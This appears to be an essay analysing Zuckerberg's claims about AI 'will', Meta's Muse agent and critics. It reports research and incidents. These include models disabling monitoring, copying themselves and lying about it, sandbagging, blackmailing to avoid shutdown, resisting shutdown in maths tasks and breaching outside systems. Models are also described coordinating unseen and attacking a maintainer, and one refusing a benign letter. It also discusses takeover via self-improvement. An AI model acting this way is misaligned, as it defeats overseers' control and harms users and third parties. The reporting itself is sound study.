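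Making an agent indifferent to shutdown can also make it worse at its task. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in grid games to have no preference between long and short runs. Thorstad describes a game in which pressing a button gives the agent three extra moves, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but a perfectly indifferent one presses it only half the time.

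### The tests behind Rogan's story

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran the tests that Rogan had heard about and published them in December 2024. Its researchers gave o1 and several other models a goal, such as speeding up the adoption of renewable energy, and in most of the tests told them to pursue it at all costs. They also left documents where the models would find them. In some tests, the documents revealed that the developers wanted something else and were monitoring the model or planning to replace it.

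According to OpenAI's report on o1, the model tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of runs, and in 2% it tried to copy itself over its replacement. It usually denied this when testers questioned it. The popular version of the story left out how rare the behaviour was and that the model had copied fake files in a simulation.

Zuckerberg's guess that it depended on the goal fits most of Apollo's results, but not all of them. In rare cases, models schemed when they had a goal but no instruction to pursue it at all costs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. It did so even when the testers had given it no goal. Apollo attributed this to a goal of being helpful that the model had acquired in training, though its developers hadn't asked for a model that would deceive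 them to stay helpful.

### Blackmail with and without a conflict

In tests in 2025, Anthropic varied the goal more systematically. In the best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company reads emails showing that a supervisor plans to shut it down at five o'clock and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* extended the tests to models from other developers. The researchers gave the models only harmless business goals, then either threatened to replace them or changed the company's direction to conflict with those goals.

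Models from every developer turned to blackmail or leaking secrets in at least some cases when the scenario left no other way to avoid replacement or reach the goal. The Jerusalem Post reports misconduct by Claude Opus 4 in as many as 96% of tests, and Fortune (2025) reports that the lowest blackmail rate among the top models was 79%, for DeepSeek-R1. In a harsher scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived", and high rates in a scenario designed to restrict a model's options are weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

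The condition without a conflict is the hardest to reconcile with Zuckerberg's reply. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would have the same priorities, yet most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Bostrom's version of the argument doesn't easily explain the result either, since a successor with the same priorities should have been acceptable. Some models didn't believe that the priorities were the same. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it, and a few asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic thought there were probably several causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

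Imitation is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, which the researchers called "peer preservation". They suggested that the models might be copying the human instinct to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously predict this behaviour, because another model's survival needn't help a model with its own task. If the models are imitating people, some apparent self-preservation in other tests may also come from human text and involve little strategy.

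Newer models have generally done better on the original scenarios. In a small rerun of Anthropic's code, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never took the harmful action, while Gemini 3.0 Pro took it more often than any other model tested. Simple warnings had little effect on the rate of harmful actions, but a strict ranking of which instructions to put first cut it sharply. Claude often recognised that it was in a test, so its results may overstate how well it would behave elsewhere.

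In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for new failures in simulations with at least fourteen models from six developers. It also points to a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent targeted him as an obstacle to its task, although nothing threatened its survival.

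### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. A model could use the command anyway and lose the rest of the task, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

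When the researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they added that this applied even if the task was unfinished. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they said that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction came first. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but counted anything except immediately going ahead with the shutdown as a failure. Gemini complied in 7% of runs with no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when they told it beforehand to allow the shutdown. When they also told it that this took priority and explained which command to use, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and it did so again when they said that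 a newer model would replace it. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. BlueDot later published a small replication on o4-mini that found some resistance under Palisade's wording and none under the clearer wording.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also moved the shutdown to after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time. The four steps predict this, because a system that has finished its task no longer needs to stay on. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake should have resisted here too, unless that wish was too weak to override an instruction.

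Palisade's researchers largely agreed. They said they had never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and that the resistance came from something like a drive to complete the task. They disputed only that clearer wording always removes the resistance, since Grok 4 still resisted occasionally. They also pointed out that testers can nearly always find a prompt that stops a particular bad behaviour, but that finding one doesn't explain what caused the behaviour.

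Thorstad adds that the models were doing maths problems, where resistance harmed nobody, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that an AI would fight shutdown during a catastrophe, though they better support the modest claim that a capable model may work around an attempt to stop it because someone asked it to finish a task.

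The shutdown tests support Zuckerberg's reply to Rogan fairly well, because the models' behaviour depended heavily on what people told them. But the researchers found the right wording after seeing the problem, in a test they had designed with a single conflict. Someone who asks an agent to finish a report by Friday is unlikely to add what it should do if a colleague tries to switch it off before then.

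## How the position changed when Meta built agents

On 8 September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent that runs errands and long projects for its users. It has little in common with the idle program that Zuckerberg described to Rogan. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that users can ask it to send an email, book a trip, plan a year of exercise or set up a business. It opens a browser, fills out forms and negotiates for them. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, promotes the agent by contrasting it with chatbots: "It doesn't just answer questions, it actually does the work."

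龙 writes in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, a Chinese account of an interview Zuckerberg gave on 25 September, that Meta keeps Muse going with what it calls a heartbeat. At regular intervals, the agent wakes up, checks the user's goals and continues unfinished tasks. Because the goals are still the user's, the heartbeat doesn't give the model a will in Zuckerberg's sense.

Meta added guardrails of the kind Zuckerberg mentioned to Rogan. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, and a separate module holds the user's passwords so the agent can't read them. A second agent, Sentinel, monitors what goes in and out and blocks risky actions until the user approves them.

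*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published a few weeks after the launch, cites internal data showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. So perhaps a million people a week were using the agent without prompting it, which is hard to imagine with a chatbot.

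Muse is an early version of a more ambitious agent. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg signed on 10 August 2026, he promises everyone an agent that "will work 24/7 on your behalf" on their health, career, finances and relationships. His own agent already monitors his sleep, watches him train, plans weekend baking recipes for him and his daughter, and orders the ingredients. He also expects AI to do scientific research by testing and refining hypotheses over weeks or months.

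### Why developers move from answering to acting

The independent writer Gwern Branwen predicted this shift in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He was answering people who hoped to avoid the dangers of AI by building only tools, which give advice and let a person decide whether to act on it. A map program, for example, suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. The "want" in his title is a joke about market pressure. He argued that developers would turn tools into agents for two reasons.

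One reason to build agents is economic. If a person has to approve every step, the system can only work as fast as that person, and somebody has to pay for their time. In a business like high-frequency trading, where fractions of a second matter, a program that only gives advice is close to useless. A company that lets its AI act can therefore beat a competitor that doesn't, even if their models are equally intelligent.

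Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its data, experiments or lines of thought will learn more from the same resources than one that passively takes what it receives. This applies even to a system that only answers questions. A model that can run code will usually explain a bug in it better than a model that can only read it. So a developer who only wants better answers still has a reason to add some agency.

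Zuckerberg makes a version of the economic argument in Meta's essay. He writes that a person can ask only a limited number of questions in a day, while superintelligence could invent an unlimited number of valuable things for them. A chatbot that only responds to questions is idle most of the time. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes coding agents as some of the first AI products that businesses will pay meaningful money for, because they can work unsupervised. Meta launched its own in August.

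Branwen's argument depends on incentives, which could change if a law or a few expensive lawsuits made it cheaper to keep a person in the loop. Many tasks, such as translating a letter, also need hardly any agency. But the argument explains why the chatbot of January 2025 was a poor guide to what Meta would be selling twenty months later. The chatbot lacked agency partly because nobody had yet made agents reliable enough to sell.

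### Alignment with each user

An agent that works around the clock needs goals, and the essay says they should come from the user. Alignment usually means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. Zuckerberg defines it as making sure agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety limits. He complains that other labs use alignment to impose one set of values on everyone. His example is a model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical.

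In July he had already rejected the alternative, a single benevolent superintelligence. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) reports that he called it "literally impossible" for such a system to be aligned with everyone at once. People disagree about what they want, so a single system would have to favour some of them over others. He seems to be right, but this disagreement doesn't rule out an AI that pursues something nobody asked for, which is a much greater worry than an AI that prefers one reasonable compromise to another.

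His account of how to get agents aligned is weaker. He argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to an agent they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This doesn't follow, because people can trust an agent that doesn't serve them. An agent might also handle a million restaurant bookings perfectly and still do something terrible when it first gets control of something important, because the bookings never tested that. Widespread use would reveal many ordinary failures, which is valuable, but it is bad at revealing failures that are rare, hidden or specific to situations that haven't come up yet.

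The definition also barely addresses users who want to do harm, since an agent that shares a criminal's goals is aligned under it until it reaches a legal or safety limit. Zuckerberg answers that everybody else will have agents too, and that the police and military will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He made the same argument to Rogan about AI defending one system against AI from another.

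### Recursive self-improvement and the compute argument

The essay's subject is least like a chatbot when it discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems, including themselves. An AI might find a cheaper way to train models, and the resulting model might be better at finding the next improvement. Progress could speed up a great deal if each round makes the next one easier, but it would slow down if the easy improvements run out first or the experiments need more computing power than anyone has.

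Zuckerberg writes that labs will face a dilemma once AI can improve itself autonomously. Any lab that doesn't give it substantial computing power will fall behind, but a lab that does might lose control of the balance. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could outweigh everyone else combined while running on only a fraction of the world's computing power, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

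He suggests that several labs might reach this point at about the same time and check each other, but he doubts that anyone can count on an AI to be benevolent when people aren't directing it. He mainly proposes that labs and cloud companies build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to goals that people set.

Suppose the self-improving system has a share *s* of all compute and gets *k* times as much intelligence from each unit as everybody else does. It has more effective intelligence than everybody else combined when *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*, or *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With Zuckerberg's figure of 100 for *k*, that threshold is just under 1% of the world's compute. If people direct 90% and the system has the other 10%, it still has about eleven times as much effective intelligence as they do. On these assumptions,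 directing 90% of compute protects people only while the system's advantage per unit is less than ninefold.

The promise works much better if the improvements spread. If everyone's agents become 100 times as efficient too, people keep their nine-to-one lead. Zuckerberg probably has something like this in mind, since he writes elsewhere in the essay that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months. But he also writes that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable", and a system that improves itself quickly could do a lot in that time. He doesn't discuss what happens if the self-improving system designs the models that run everyone's personal agents. Those agents could then keep it in check only if it designed them honestly.

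### Does this contradict what he told Rogan?

Zuckerberg then writes that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". This is roughly what he meant by "will" in 2025, when he told Rogan that AI could be intelligent without it. He says labs should watch the system's objectives carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. But he considers an AI that directs its own goals "not inherently harmful by itself", even if many people don't share those goals, as long as the balance of power favours people.

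Zuckerberg concedes more than he needs to with the words "by definition." Engineers could tell a system to make its own training cheaper, as in his example of the 100-fold gain, and it would then be improving itself to meet their goal. Whether it also developed its own goals would depend on how it was trained and how much it was allowed to decide. Still, he evidently expects there to be systems with a will, in his sense, and thinks competing labs will have to run them.

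One can read all this as consistent with the 2025 remark. Zuckerberg claimed only that AI can lack a will, and he had already warned about autonomy in 2023. The personal agents in the essay still get their goals from their users, so most of the AI he wants to build would have no will in his sense, even though it would work continuously.

On the other reading, Zuckerberg has changed his argument for why people shouldn't fear AI. He told Rogan that intelligent machines needn't want anything and that widely shared AI would keep any one system in check. The August essay keeps only the second point. It doesn't mention consciousness, and where it discusses machines with goals of their own, its reassurance is that they would be outnumbered.

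Both readings are accurate, but the second matters more to someone who shares Rogan's fear. Zuckerberg hasn't contradicted what he said, but a listener who was reassured in January 2025 because ChatGPT just sits there can't get that reassurance from the essay. His policy advice has also changed. In 2023 he wanted people to work out how to govern autonomy before building autonomous systems. In 2026 he warns that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead, though he allows that a longer lead might leave time for more safety work.

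Zuckerberg does offer some oversight. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. But a lab can run a self-improving system for a long time without releasing it, and he himself says the most dangerous scenario is one in which labs keep powerful models for themselves.

### The Muse Spark incident

Five days before the essay appeared, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. *L'IA «Muse Spark» de Meta a exploité une faille de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* dates the disclosure to 5 August and calls it the third such case in recent weeks, after cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

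Meta blamed Irregular, the company it had hired to run the test. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Irregular had misconfigured the test, which let the model reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in a third party's service. Irregular said the cause was a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Meta promised a full retrospective.

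This doesn't prove that the model had a will. Cybersecurity tests include hacking tasks, and a model that keeps hacking after someone accidentally leaves it a way out of the test may simply be doing its task in the wrong place. Meta didn't say in its statement what the model's instructions were, or whether it could have known the target was real. OpenAI's case is clearer. It had told its models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for the task. That looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, in service of a goal that people had supplied.

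These incidents probably don't disprove Zuckerberg's reply to Rogan that it depends on what goal you give it, but that isn't much comfort to the companies that were hacked. Meta's model attacked an outside service even though nobody at Meta wanted it to, whether or not it had a goal of its own. The incident also shows how easily ordinary human error can make a barrier fail.

OpenAI's case is also a reason not to assume that a large number of AI agents will automatically police one another. Osmonbekov reports that before the breach, OpenAI's models had used an internal message board to help each other with tasks without the company's knowledge. Agents from competing labs, serving different people, might cooperate less, and Zuckerberg wants several labs whose models have different values.

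### The critics, and Zuckerberg's reply

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, pointed to these incidents when the essay came out. He asked what makes Meta think anyone could control something far smarter and faster than today's models (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI and companies to build "controllable AI tools" instead. If Branwen is right about the incentives, companies won't stick to tools voluntarily, which helps explain why Aguirre turns to governments.

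Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg turns safety into a question of who holds power, when the urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. The column compares his plan to giving everyone a dragon in the name of safety. It also says he never explains how to deal with a harm that society can't learn from and correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. The writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, but the objection is a good one. On biological risk, Zuckerberg proposes controlling physical materials, developing cures faster and changing strategy if harmful examples appear, but if the first example were a bad enough pandemic, it would be too late to change strategy.

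Balance works best where defenders can repair the damage and both sides have similar tools. Software is fairly promising because a defender's AI can find and fix a hole before an attacker's AI uses it. With a pathogen, one attacker has to succeed only once, and a billion well-behaved personal agents don't remove that danger.

In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) questions how distributed the power would be, since Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's compute. Even if ten million people each direct a Muse, one company still trains the model and owns the machines. Zuckerberg has promised open models and a private mode that even Meta can't see into, which would reduce users' dependence on Meta but not remove it.

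In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for pacing the development of AI, but Zuckerberg didn't join them. In a post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that labs already have good reasons to be careful. He said people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that set products apart, and a lab that neglects them will fall behind. In his view, labs also face significant liability if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security without calling on anyone else to do the same. He also said Meta had committed the significant majority of its compute to serving people, but he gave no figure.

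These incentives should work well on failures that customers notice. An agent that books the wrong flight will lose that customer. But customers also reward agents for pushing past obstacles, the habit that caused trouble in the shutdown tests. The incentives are weakest inside the lab, where the model that breached another company was still being tested and had no customers. A self-improving system of the kind the essay describes would be in the same position, and liability would be a threat only if a court and a solvent company still existed after the harm.
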